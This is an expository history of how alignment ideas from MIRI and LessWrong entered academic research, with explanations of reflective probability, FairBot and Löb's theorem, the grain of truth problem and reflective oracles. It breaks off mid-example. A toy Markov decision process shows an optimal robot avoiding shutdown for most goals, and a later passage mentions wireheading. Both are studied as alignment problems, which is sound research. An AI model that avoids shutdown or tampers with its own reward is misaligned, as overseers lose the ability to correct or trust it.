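# How researchers moved alignment ideas from MIRI and LessWrong into university research

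## The institutions, the routes and what formalizing an idea means

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Much of the early thinking happened outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and a small circle of collaborators, readers and critics argued the ideas out in blog posts, on an internet forum and at workshops in Berkeley, California. Between about 2006 and 2026, some of those ideas became theorems, experiments and doctoral dissertations at Berkeley, Oxford, Oregon State, the Australian National University and other universities. Workshop lists, acknowledgements, CVs and occasional frank accounts of who thought of what show which people brought the ideas there.

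### Four institutions

The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For years the institute also ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught rational thinking. Singularity University, an unrelated organization, acquired the conference in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January and said that it had stopped teaching and would now do only research. The staff modeled the name on the bland names of university laboratories, partly because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or "partisan".

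LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky's posts became the initial material for the LessWrong forum in February 2009. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, hoping to find and train people who could do it, which made the forum a recruiting device almost from the start. *A Brief History of LessWrong* recounts that activity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016 and that a team led by Oliver Habryka took over in 2017.

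The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018. It replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site that MIRI had built and maintained for two years. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained that only members could post directly, but every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. Members could promote good comments and posts from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. After enough promotions and enough votes from members, the software would recommend a newcomer for membership, so a student with no connections could, in principle, get in through their writing.

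The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the only one of the four inside a university. CHAI's announcement, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 29 August 2016. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, headed the center. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start it. In *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the foundation's staff argued that a center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers on it, and that a well-funded home at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. They saw only a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisors.

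### Why universities had no place for these ideas around 2010

The foundation was funding work that had not existed a few years earlier. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described the members as leading AI researchers. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who co-chaired the panel, later recalled in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panelists wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. He wrote that warnings about risk "came from outside AI" and that the panelists found them too alarmist.

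So the objection was partly to the people making the argument. It faded for reasons that had little to do with MIRI. Five years later, Selman reported that sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception had started to work. By 2016, CHAI listed him as a collaborator.

The change was slower elsewhere. In the newsletter Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics thought of alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The forum writers did not try very hard to get into academic research. Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning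 venues, and posted their answers on LessWrong in 2023. They said that the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it.

MIRI saw technical research as one way into academia, since professors could check a proof even if they thought talk of superintelligence was silly. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) said that technical research got much more "traction with academia" than strategy research did.

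### From a claim to a definition

Formalizing an idea means restating it as a definition precise enough to use in theorems or experiments. MIRI (2013) used the word this way after its first workshop, in November 2012, when it credited "a careful formalization of probabilistic logic" with getting around several old paradoxes of self-reference. Most of the alignment research that later came out of computer science departments used Markov decision processes instead of logic.

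A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a set of actions. Transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that the agent lands in state s′ if it takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state, and it alone defines the agent's goal.

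A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. If an agent starts in state s₀ and follows π, it passes through some sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the value of the policy is the expected sum of the rewards along the way:

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s, and an optimal policy is one that reaches it from every state. Optimal value also obeys a simple rule, which is what makes it possible to compute:

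V\*(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

In words: the reward here, plus the discounted value of the best next step.

One informal claim is that a machine with almost any goal will avoid its own shutdown. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means. A simple model has a robot at a desk that can go to the kitchen, go to the library, or wait and be switched off. The robot stays in whichever state it reaches, and "off" is a state with a reward like the others. If the reward per step is 1 in the kitchen, 0.5 in the library, and 0 at the desk and in "off", and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then going to the kitchen has a value of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Going to the library has a value of 4.5 and waiting has a value of 0, so the optimal policy is to go to the kitchen, which avoids shutdown.

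That covers one goal, but the claim was about almost any goal, so "almost any" also needs a definition. One option is to draw the rewards for "off", the kitchen and the library independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The optimal policy goes for whichever outcome has the highest reward, so the robot waits to be switched off only one time in three. With ten rooms instead of two, it waits one time in eleven.

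The formal claim is still recognizable, but it differs slightly from the informal one. In this model, the robot walks away rather than fighting over the switch, and "almost any goal" has become a fraction that depends on the number of rooms. A sceptic can now object specifically to the random draw, since engineers don't choose reward functions at random. Alex Turner's dissertation at Oregon State University took up the general version of this question. Formalizing an idea always involves trade-offs like these, and it matters who makes them, because someone else with the same informal idea might have written down a different model.

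### Five routes

Researchers moved between the informal alignment community and universities in several ways. Some went from a doctoral program to MIRI. Scott Garrabrant attended a MIRI decision theory workshop in May 2015 as a visitor from UCLA, and by August 2016 he was attending as MIRI staff. Others went from MIRI to a doctorate. Ryan Carey was at MIRI in 2016 and 2017 and later did doctoral work at Oxford. Still others, such as Turner, turned their forum posts into a dissertation.

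Universities also hired people whom MIRI or the forums had shaped. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Andrew Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, was a research fellow at MIRI and then became a research scientist at CHAI. His career shows how easily the routes overlap, since he went from a doctoral program to MIRI and then from MIRI to a university.

Short visits were the lightest form of contact. Jan Leike attended a MIRI workshop in Oxford in November 2013, while at the University of Freiburg, and another in Berkeley in June 2015, while at the Australian National University. Many more people visited than took a job, and the influence of visits is the easiest to overstate.

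### What counts as evidence of a link

Attendance at the same event is the weakest evidence that an idea passed between two people, because it shows only that they were in the same building, sometimes briefly. Of the twelve participants in MIRI's three-week workshop of April 2013, only five stayed for the whole of it, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. A CV is somewhat better evidence, since a year on the staff means daily contact, but it doesn't show what anyone talked about. A citation at least ties the researcher to a specific piece of writing, though authors also cite work they found after the fact or that a reviewer told them to cite. An acknowledgement is stronger again because it names someone who helped with the paper.

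The best evidence is a researcher's own account of where the idea came from. Memory and vanity can distort such accounts, so they are most convincing when the researcher credits someone else. MIRI's *Greetings from The Executive Director* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, "showed up with the idea" behind the main result of the November 2012 workshop. The four people present spent the following week proving that one version of it after another would not work.

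An attendance list for that workshop has one Berkeley visitor, one MIRI host and two people from Google. On the central idea, the host learned from the visitor, though a reader with only the list would probably guess the reverse.

### The workshop lists and their errors

Most of the available information about visitors comes from one web page, MIRI's *Research Workshops*, which covers 27 events from November 2012 to July 2018. For most events it lists every participant's name and affiliation, and it often includes a few lines on the topics. Because affiliations change between entries, the page is also a rough record of careers and can be used to date Garrabrant's and Leike's moves.

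MIRI's *Research Workshops* page exists in two versions, though, and one has copying errors. In the faulty version, the entry for April 2013 repeats the eight participants of July 2013, and the entry for April 2017 repeats the ten participants of November 2017. The first error is clear because MIRI's review of 2013 counted twelve people in April and eight in July, and its announcement before the April workshop named the same twelve as the correct version. For April 2017, the only evidence is the two versions themselves. The correct one lists seventeen people, including students and engineers, which fits a workshop for people with machine learning backgrounds, while the faulty one lists the group that met in November to compare MIRI's research with Christiano's.

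The errors would mislead anyone tracing ideas. The faulty April 2013 entry omits Christiano and Patrick LaVictoire, although two of the three problems that progressed most that month built on their work. It also wrongly includes Abram Demski, who came in July. The faulty April 2017 entry omits Lawrence Chan, then at the University of Pennsylvania, who was a CHAI intern the next summer.

CHAI (2018) published its own notice of that summer's workshop, listing Turner and Chan on the CHAI side and Evan Hubinger on MIRI's. The names and nearly all of the wording match MIRI's account, which suggests that one organization copied the other. CHAI's notice is therefore weaker confirmation than an independent account would be.

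Even the sound version of MIRI's page has gaps. For four workshops in May and June 2016, it lists institutions but no people. Oregon State is listed for a meeting on transparency in AI systems, but that is no evidence about whether Turner attended. The page omits other meetings altogether. It has no entry for a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford, hosted in collaboration with MIRI, though FHI named Christiano, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Katja Grace among those who attended. A name's absence from the page is therefore poor evidence that the person never attended a workshop.

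## 2006 to 2014: Visiting fellows, the first workshops and the logic of self-reference

In June 2009, more than three years before the first research workshop, MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) began paying for people to come to California and work on its research problems.

### The visiting fellows

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, in the San Francisco Bay Area, to work on projects for the Singularity Institute (SIAI). Later that year the institute invited applications year-round in a forum post, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The institute covered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but paid no stipend. By May 2010, when it posted *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, fellows were staying for one week to three months.

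Fellows edited a forecasting website, improved the LessWrong wiki and wrote about decision theory. They could also write conference and journal papers to "seed academic literatures" on the risks of AI. The institute suggested several topics, including what kinds of goal systems could easily arise and what portion of them would be foreign to human values. Turner studied a similar question at Oregon State about a decade later, but the resemblance is not evidence that he had read the post.

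The institute wanted people who had won math competitions, but it also asked for managers, web programmers and people with a legal background. A software developer from Sweden who came for five weeks in 2009 described working on the Singularity Summit website and on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton, who were also at the house, and discussing "weird forms of decision theories" in between. Several commenters said an older document, written around 2002, had put them off applying by insisting on how exceptional the programmers of a safe AI would have to be.

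The fellows' accounts are mostly about motivation and companionship. One said they came away understanding what was going on in the field instead of guessing. The program seems to have been an indirect way, at best, of getting ideas into universities. It taught people which problems the institute cared about, but none of these fellows describes leaving with a theorem or a thesis topic.

### Four people and one idea

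The first workshop, from 11 to 18 November 2012, was much smaller and had a narrower subject. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, joined Yudkowsky and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Christiano proposed using a fixed-point theorem to build a system of probabilities that could describe itself.

MIRI cared about self-description because machines might rewrite their own code. Such a machine would have to judge the soundness of a successor that reasoned in much the same way it did. Two classical theorems, Tarski's on truth and Löb's on proof, limit how far a logical system can be used to establish its own soundness. The November workshop dealt with Tarski's theorem. MIRI said that a similar approach might work around Löb's, but that nobody had explored this yet.

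The four wrote up the result in a draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Christiano presented the work at Harvard's logic seminar on 15 October 2013, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth*.

### Tarski's theorem

A formal language that can express arithmetic can also express statements about its own sentences, because logicians can give every sentence a code number and treat statements about sentences as statements about numbers. In 1936 Alfred Tarski showed that no such language can contain a predicate "True" that applies correctly to all of its own sentences. If it did, one could write a sentence G that says "G is not true". G would then be true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction.

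Logicians usually respond in one of two ways. Some build a hierarchy of languages, each of which can discuss truth only in the languages below it. Others let sentences like G be neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found the second response unsatisfying because it set no limit on how many sentences would be undefined. For anyone concerned with self-reference, many ordinary properties would be undefined along with the deliberate paradoxes.

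They instead gave every sentence a probability. The LessWrong post *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* goes through the draft line by line and is the easiest way to follow its approach.

### The reflection principle

Let P be a function that gives each sentence φ a number P(φ). P is coherent if there is a way to draw a complete possible world, which logicians call a model, at random so that, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the chance that φ holds in it. Tautologies then have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and the probability of φ is the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ".

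Now add to the language a symbol for P itself. P(φ) without quotation marks is the actual number. P('φ') with quotation marks is a phrase inside the language that means "the probability of φ". Coherence alone doesn't make the two agree. A coherent P could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 0 to the sentence "the probability of φ is 1". The obvious remedy is to require that

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P( a < P('φ') < b ) = 1

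for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b. In words, the probability of φ lies in an interval exactly when P is certain that it does.

No P can meet this requirement, because the liar paradox recurs with a sentence G that says "the probability of G is less than 1". If P(G) < 1, the rule gives probability 1 to the statement that P(G) < 1, which is G itself, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then the statement that P(G) < 1 has probability 1, and reading the rule from right to left gives P(G) < 1.

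Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction of the rule:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P('φ') < b ) = 1

A probability function that obeys this rule, called the reflection principle, can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but never exactly.

The sentence H, "the probability of H is below one half", shows how the weaker rule avoids the paradox. If P(H) were 0.7, the principle, applied to the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, would give probability 1 to the statement that H's probability lies in that interval. H would then be certainly false and have probability 0, which contradicts 0.7. If P(H) were 0.3, the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 would make it certain that H's probability is below one half. H would then be certainly true and have probability 1, which contradicts 0.3. Every other value above or below one half fails in the same way.

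The argument fails when P(H) is exactly one half. Any open interval around one half, however narrow, includes numbers both above and below it, so being certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501 does not settle whether H is true. P(H) = ½ is therefore consistent, and no other value is. Anyone outside the system can see that H is false, because one half is not below one half. Yet P gives H a probability of one half, because its information about its own value is not precise enough to rule H out.

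### The fixed-point proof

The fixed-point theorem was needed to show that some P handles all sentences at once, because one well-behaved sentence doesn't establish this. H also illustrates how the theorem works. Let x be a candidate value for P(H), and take a probability function that assigns probability 1 to P(H) lying in each open interval containing x. Under that function, H must have probability 1 if x is below one half and probability 0 if x is above one half. If x is exactly one half, H can have any probability from 0 to 1.

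On a graph, this is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at the midpoint and a horizontal line at height 0. A value is consistent if it is allowed when x equals that value, so it lies where the graph crosses the diagonal. They cross on the vertical part, at one half. Without the vertical part, the graph would jump over the diagonal and there would be no solution.

The full proof does this for all sentences at once. It starts with the set of coherent probability functions that give probability 1 to the axioms of some base theory, such as standard set theory. Each function is a point in a space with one dimension for every sentence. The set is convex, so any mixture of two of its functions also belongs to it. It is also compact, so a sequence of its points cannot converge to a point outside it.

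Next, for any function Q in the set, write down every statement of the form "the probability of φ is between a and b" that is true of Q. Let f(Q) be the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to all of these statements. At least one such function always exists, because we can take any world in which the axioms hold and interpret the symbol P there as Q.

By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a map like f, from points to convex sets, must send some point to a set that contains it, provided the graph of f is closed, meaning that a limit of allowed pairs is itself allowed. Using open intervals makes the graph closed. If a sequence of functions approaches Q, their values eventually enter any open interval around Q's values, so the certainties carry over to the limit, whereas certainties about exact values would not. The theorem therefore gives a Q that belongs to f(Q), and such a Q is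 certain of every open interval that correctly describes it, which is the reflection principle.

The proof shows that a suitable P exists without saying how to compute one. A later post, *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, describes a version that a program can approach in the limit, which its writer found with Sam Eisenstat. The post calls the method "technical and not fundamental", because it works by keeping the base theory from knowing much about P.

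A second limitation is that a function that obeys the principle can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does, because that would lead to a contradiction. The principle therefore only partly solves the problem of how a machine could trust its successor. According to MIRI, participants at the April 2013 workshop found an improved version of the principle.

Forum readers also checked the draft. In the comments on the walkthrough, several noticed that its axioms for coherence were too weak to prove that "p and q" has the same probability as "q and p". One suggested reversing the order of a conjunction in the first axiom, and the others worked out that this fixed the problem. The error was small, but finding such errors is normally the work of a journal's referees.

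### Catrin Campbell-Moore's dissertation

Campbell-Moore was a doctoral student in philosophy at Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich when she attended MIRI's workshop in Oxford in November 2013. The eleven participants worked on probabilistic logic and reflective agents, among other things. Three years later she published a dissertation on sentences that describe their own probability. Her attendance and the dissertation's title are not enough to conclude that she got her topic in Oxford.

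In the preface to her dissertation, *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) thanked her supervisor, the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who "gave me the original idea and motivation". Leitgeb had published a paper on the subject in 2012. Michael Caie had written about it earlier, in his 2011 dissertation at Berkeley, where Christiano was a student when he came to MIRI's workshop. Campbell-Moore did not mention MIRI in the preface, but she thanked Greg Wheeler, a Munich colleague who also attended the Oxford workshop, for his part in a reading group.

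She knew the MIRI result, which appears in her dissertation and in the 2015 journal article on which she based the dissertation's third chapter. The article's reference list shows that she accessed the draft online on 10 June 2013, five months before the Oxford workshop. She may have learned more about it at the workshop, but no document shows what.

Her motivation was different from MIRI's. She wanted formal languages to be able to express things that people say and believe, and she adapted an example about a woman named Alice to show that these include self-reference. Alice's boss is insecure and will promote her only if she lacks confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half. The sentence "Alice will be promoted" then behaves just like H. A language that forbade such sentences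 couldn't describe Alice's situation. It would also have to exclude general statements such as "Chris has some non-extremal degrees of belief", because a language that allows those also allows self-reference.

The problem for her was introspection, the idea that a person who has some degree of belief is certain of having it. Sentences like H make introspection inconsistent with the laws of probability, for essentially the same reason that the two-way rule fails. Caie had used this conflict as a reason to doubt that rational beliefs must obey those laws.

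In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), Campbell-Moore accepted that Christiano and his co-authors had shown that probability is consistent with introspection if introspection applies only to open intervals. In her dissertation she called the result interesting. She criticized their construction because it "badly" fails what philosophers call the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability that some whole number has a property should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it. For one property, the probability that some number has it is 1, although for every n the probability that one of the first n numbers has it is 0. She noted that Leitgeb's own construction fails in the same way at its final stage.

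The sentence G from the reflection argument, "the probability of G is less than 1", shows the failure. Under the one-way rule, P(G) must be 1, since any lower value would make G certain. An agent following the rule is therefore certain that the probability of G is less than 1, and so that it falls short of 1 by more than 1/n for some whole number n. But the rule also makes the agent certain that the probability of G is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, so for each particular n, it is certain that the shortfall is not more than 1/n.

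The failure follows from the reflection principle itself, so a better choice of P would not remove it. For anyone who hoped to use the result in a reasoning machine, this is a more serious criticism than the difficulty of computing P.

She solved this by restating introspection with a truth predicate. If it is *true* that the probability of φ is at least r, then that fact has probability 1. She combined this with Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which neither the liar sentence nor its negation counts as true. Sentences like H can then have a range of probabilities rather than a single value. For them, it is neither true that the probability is at least one half nor true that it isn't, so the introspection rule never applies and no contradiction follows. Her construction can also satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition. However, it departs from ordinary probability theory, since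 "the liar sentence is true or it is not" doesn't get probability 1.

Christiano and his co-authors gave up exact self-knowledge, while Campbell-Moore gave up exact probabilities. The rest of her dissertation develops alternatives, including one that keeps ordinary probabilities but replaces a single interpretation of the language with an endless sequence of revisions. She started from Leitgeb's work and treated Christiano's paper as a serious rival.

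### Programs that read each other's code

The second result of these years can be traced more clearly from forum to paper, but it also has a longer academic history. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each.

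Economists had asked in the 1980s what would happen if the players in a game were computer programs that could read each other's source code. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects, so no opponent can take advantage of it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz generalized the idea as program equilibrium, in which two people each submit a program and neither could do better by submitting a different one. Lance Fortnow and others built on this.

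Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. Adding a comment to one copy's code would make the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change the program's behavior. Running the opponent's code to see what it does won't work either, because if both programs do that, each simulates the other simulating it, forever.

Vladimir Slepnev found a way around this in an unpublished draft. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission and built a theory around it. They developed the paper at MIRI's April 2013 workshop. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most, but MIRI described the project as an improvement on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire, then a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A National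 Science Foundation grant paid for part of LaVictoire's time. The authors thanked LessWrong readers for comments on a preprint, and also thanked several well-known forum contributors, including Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Slepnev's program, which the paper calls FairBot, reads the opponent's code and searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, which are strong enough to prove facts about what programs do. As long as everything provable in PA is true, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate back.

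The outcome is much less clear when FairBot meets another FairBot. Mutual cooperation looks consistent because each program was right to cooperate, but so does mutual defection, because neither should have found a proof. One might also expect each program to wait for the other, as in the simulation case.

Löb proved in 1955 that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves. Because of this result, known as Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, even though its proofs are reliable.

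The proof of Löb's theorem also uses a self-referential sentence. Suppose that PA proves "□φ implies φ", and let ψ be the sentence "if ψ is provable, then φ". Given a proof of ψ, PA could prove that ψ is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical, and could then prove φ. So PA proves that □ψ implies □φ. Combined with the assumption, this shows that □ψ implies φ. This implication is ψ itself, so PA proves ψ. It can therefore also prove □ψ, and φ follows.

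Suppose two FairBots, perhaps written by different people, play each other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. PA can prove that □A implies B, just from reading the second program's code: if there is a proof that the first one cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. In the same way, PA proves that □B implies A.
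2. Putting these together, if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Neither has to cooperate first, because step 4 is only a conditional, and Löb's theorem makes its conclusion provable.

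Two copies of FairBot cooperate because each is written to cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and to defect otherwise. If the program were instead written to defect on finding a proof that its opponent defects, and to cooperate otherwise, the same five steps would show that two copies defect.

Because the argument depends only on what the programs do, they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as their systems have enough in common. Real programs would have to stop searching at some point, and the authors noted that a FairBot that checks every proof up to a large enough length still cooperates with itself. Andrew Critch later worked out such a bounded version in detail in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

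### PrudentBot and the limits of the result

FairBot's designers considered it a flaw that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could score higher by defecting. Some readers may see this as decency, but Barasz and colleagues replied that almost anything can count as a player who always cooperates. A cold virus, for example, "chooses" not to mutate into something that would put its host in the hospital, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

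They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second condition rules out opponents that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

The second check needs slightly stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Knowing that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent for the second check. A version that used plain PA for both checks would no longer cooperate with itself. The paper also proves that a test like the second check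 is unavoidable in its framework, where programs act only on what they can prove about behavior. Any such program that looks only at how the opponent treats it, and that cooperates with FairBot, will also cooperate with the program that always cooperates.

They failed to find a satisfactory definition of a best program, because an opponent can always reward or punish a program for some arbitrary feature, such as how it behaves against a third party. So PrudentBot is a sensible design, but nobody could show that it is optimal. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because real agents can't exchange their source code with perfect reliability and the proof searches might take an intractably long time.

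A version of the paper with the authors in a different order appeared at a workshop of AAAI-14, a major AI conference, according to the reference list of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). The same list includes work on games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma and a 2022 paper that Critch wrote with Stuart Russell and Michael Dennis. Researchers on multi-agent systems repeated the FairBot proof in an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), again using Löb's theorem.

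Unlike the reflection principle, this idea addressed a problem that game theorists had already named and answered unsatisfactorily, so the paper could present Slepnev's theorem as an improvement on Tennenholtz and Howard. Readers could see the point without caring about superintelligence. Slepnev attended MIRI's September 2013 workshop, where participants extended the work. The participant list gives his affiliation as Google.

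## 2013 to 2016: Doctoral students work on agents that reason about each other and about mathematics

Jan Leike attended his first MIRI workshop in 2013, when he was in Freiburg working with Matthias Heizmann on termination analysis, the study of how to prove that a program will eventually stop. By his second, in 2015, he was writing a doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU) under Marcus Hutter. Benya Fallenstein was at both workshops, first as a visitor from Bristol and then as a member of MIRI's staff. In 2016 Leike, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, also of MIRI, solved a problem about how rational players learn to predict each other, which game theorists had been unable to solve since the 1990s.

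In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike thanked Hutter first, for his supervision and for the theory "without which this thesis would not have existed". He thanked MIRI for enabling him to run MIRIx workshops, local research meetings, and for helping to pay for his travel. He also thanked four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong. One of them, Daniel Filan, wrote an honours thesis that Hutter and Leike supervised, and was visiting MIRI from UC Berkeley by August 2016.

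Leike's dissertation is openly about machines that surpass humans at every task. Leike wrote that serious researchers had avoided the subject for decades, leaving it mostly to "crackpots". He said he wanted to understand such machines, not to make AI more capable. One danger he described was wireheading, in which an agent changes its own reward mechanism so that it always receives the maximum reward.

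### The grain of truth problem

Suppose several players play the same game repeatedly. Each knows the rules but not how the others will play. A Bayesian player draws up a list of strategies the others might follow, gives each one a probability, and updates the probabilities as it watches them play. At every step it does whatever looks best given its current beliefs.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For any margin ε, there comes a time after which no player could gain more than ε by switching. The theorem requires each player to give some positive probability to the strategies that the others actually follow, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

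The condition is hard to meet because the other players are Bayesian too. Each one plays the best response to its own beliefs, so each player's list has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same list.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) illustrated this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the list consists of one strategy for every round t, which cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects and then defects forever, and one that defects forever only if the opponent defects. A player who believes the opponent is using one of these does best to cooperate until a defection seems likely enough, and then to defect forever. That strategy is also on the list, so two such players have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

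Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, can leave the best response off the list. Because tit-for-tat forgives, a player can do better by cooperating again after a defection, and no strategy on the list does that. Before 2016, game theorists knew of suitable lists only for small examples like the one without tit-for-tat. John Nachbar, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young, had also proved that no list could have certain combinations of desirable properties.

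Putting every computable strategy on the list doesn't work either. Hutter's theory centers on AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike showed in his dissertation that AIXI is not computable. The environments it considers are all computable, so none of them can contain another AIXI. Hutter had listed the grain of truth problem as an open question in 2009.

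### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't. The usual example, a halting oracle, can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. A halting oracle doesn't help here, because a program that has one can predict ordinary programs but can't, in general, predict another program that has one.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defined an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The programs can also flip coins, so their output may be random. Given a program M and a number p, the oracle must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random.

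The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would never return 1, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would also be wrong, because the program would always return 1. The oracle therefore has to answer 1 exactly half the time. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case either answer is allowed. The reflection principle's imprecision solved the same problem for sentences about their own probability.

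An agent can use the oracle to make a decision. Suppose that it has two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. Then it takes the action whose number the oracle returned. If action 0 pays $20, action 1 pays $15, and utility is the payoff divided by 20, E returns 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

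The same program works when the outcome depends on another agent that also consults the oracle. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. Two deterministic players who could predict each other perfectly would never settle on their choices, because whichever one was about to lose would switch.

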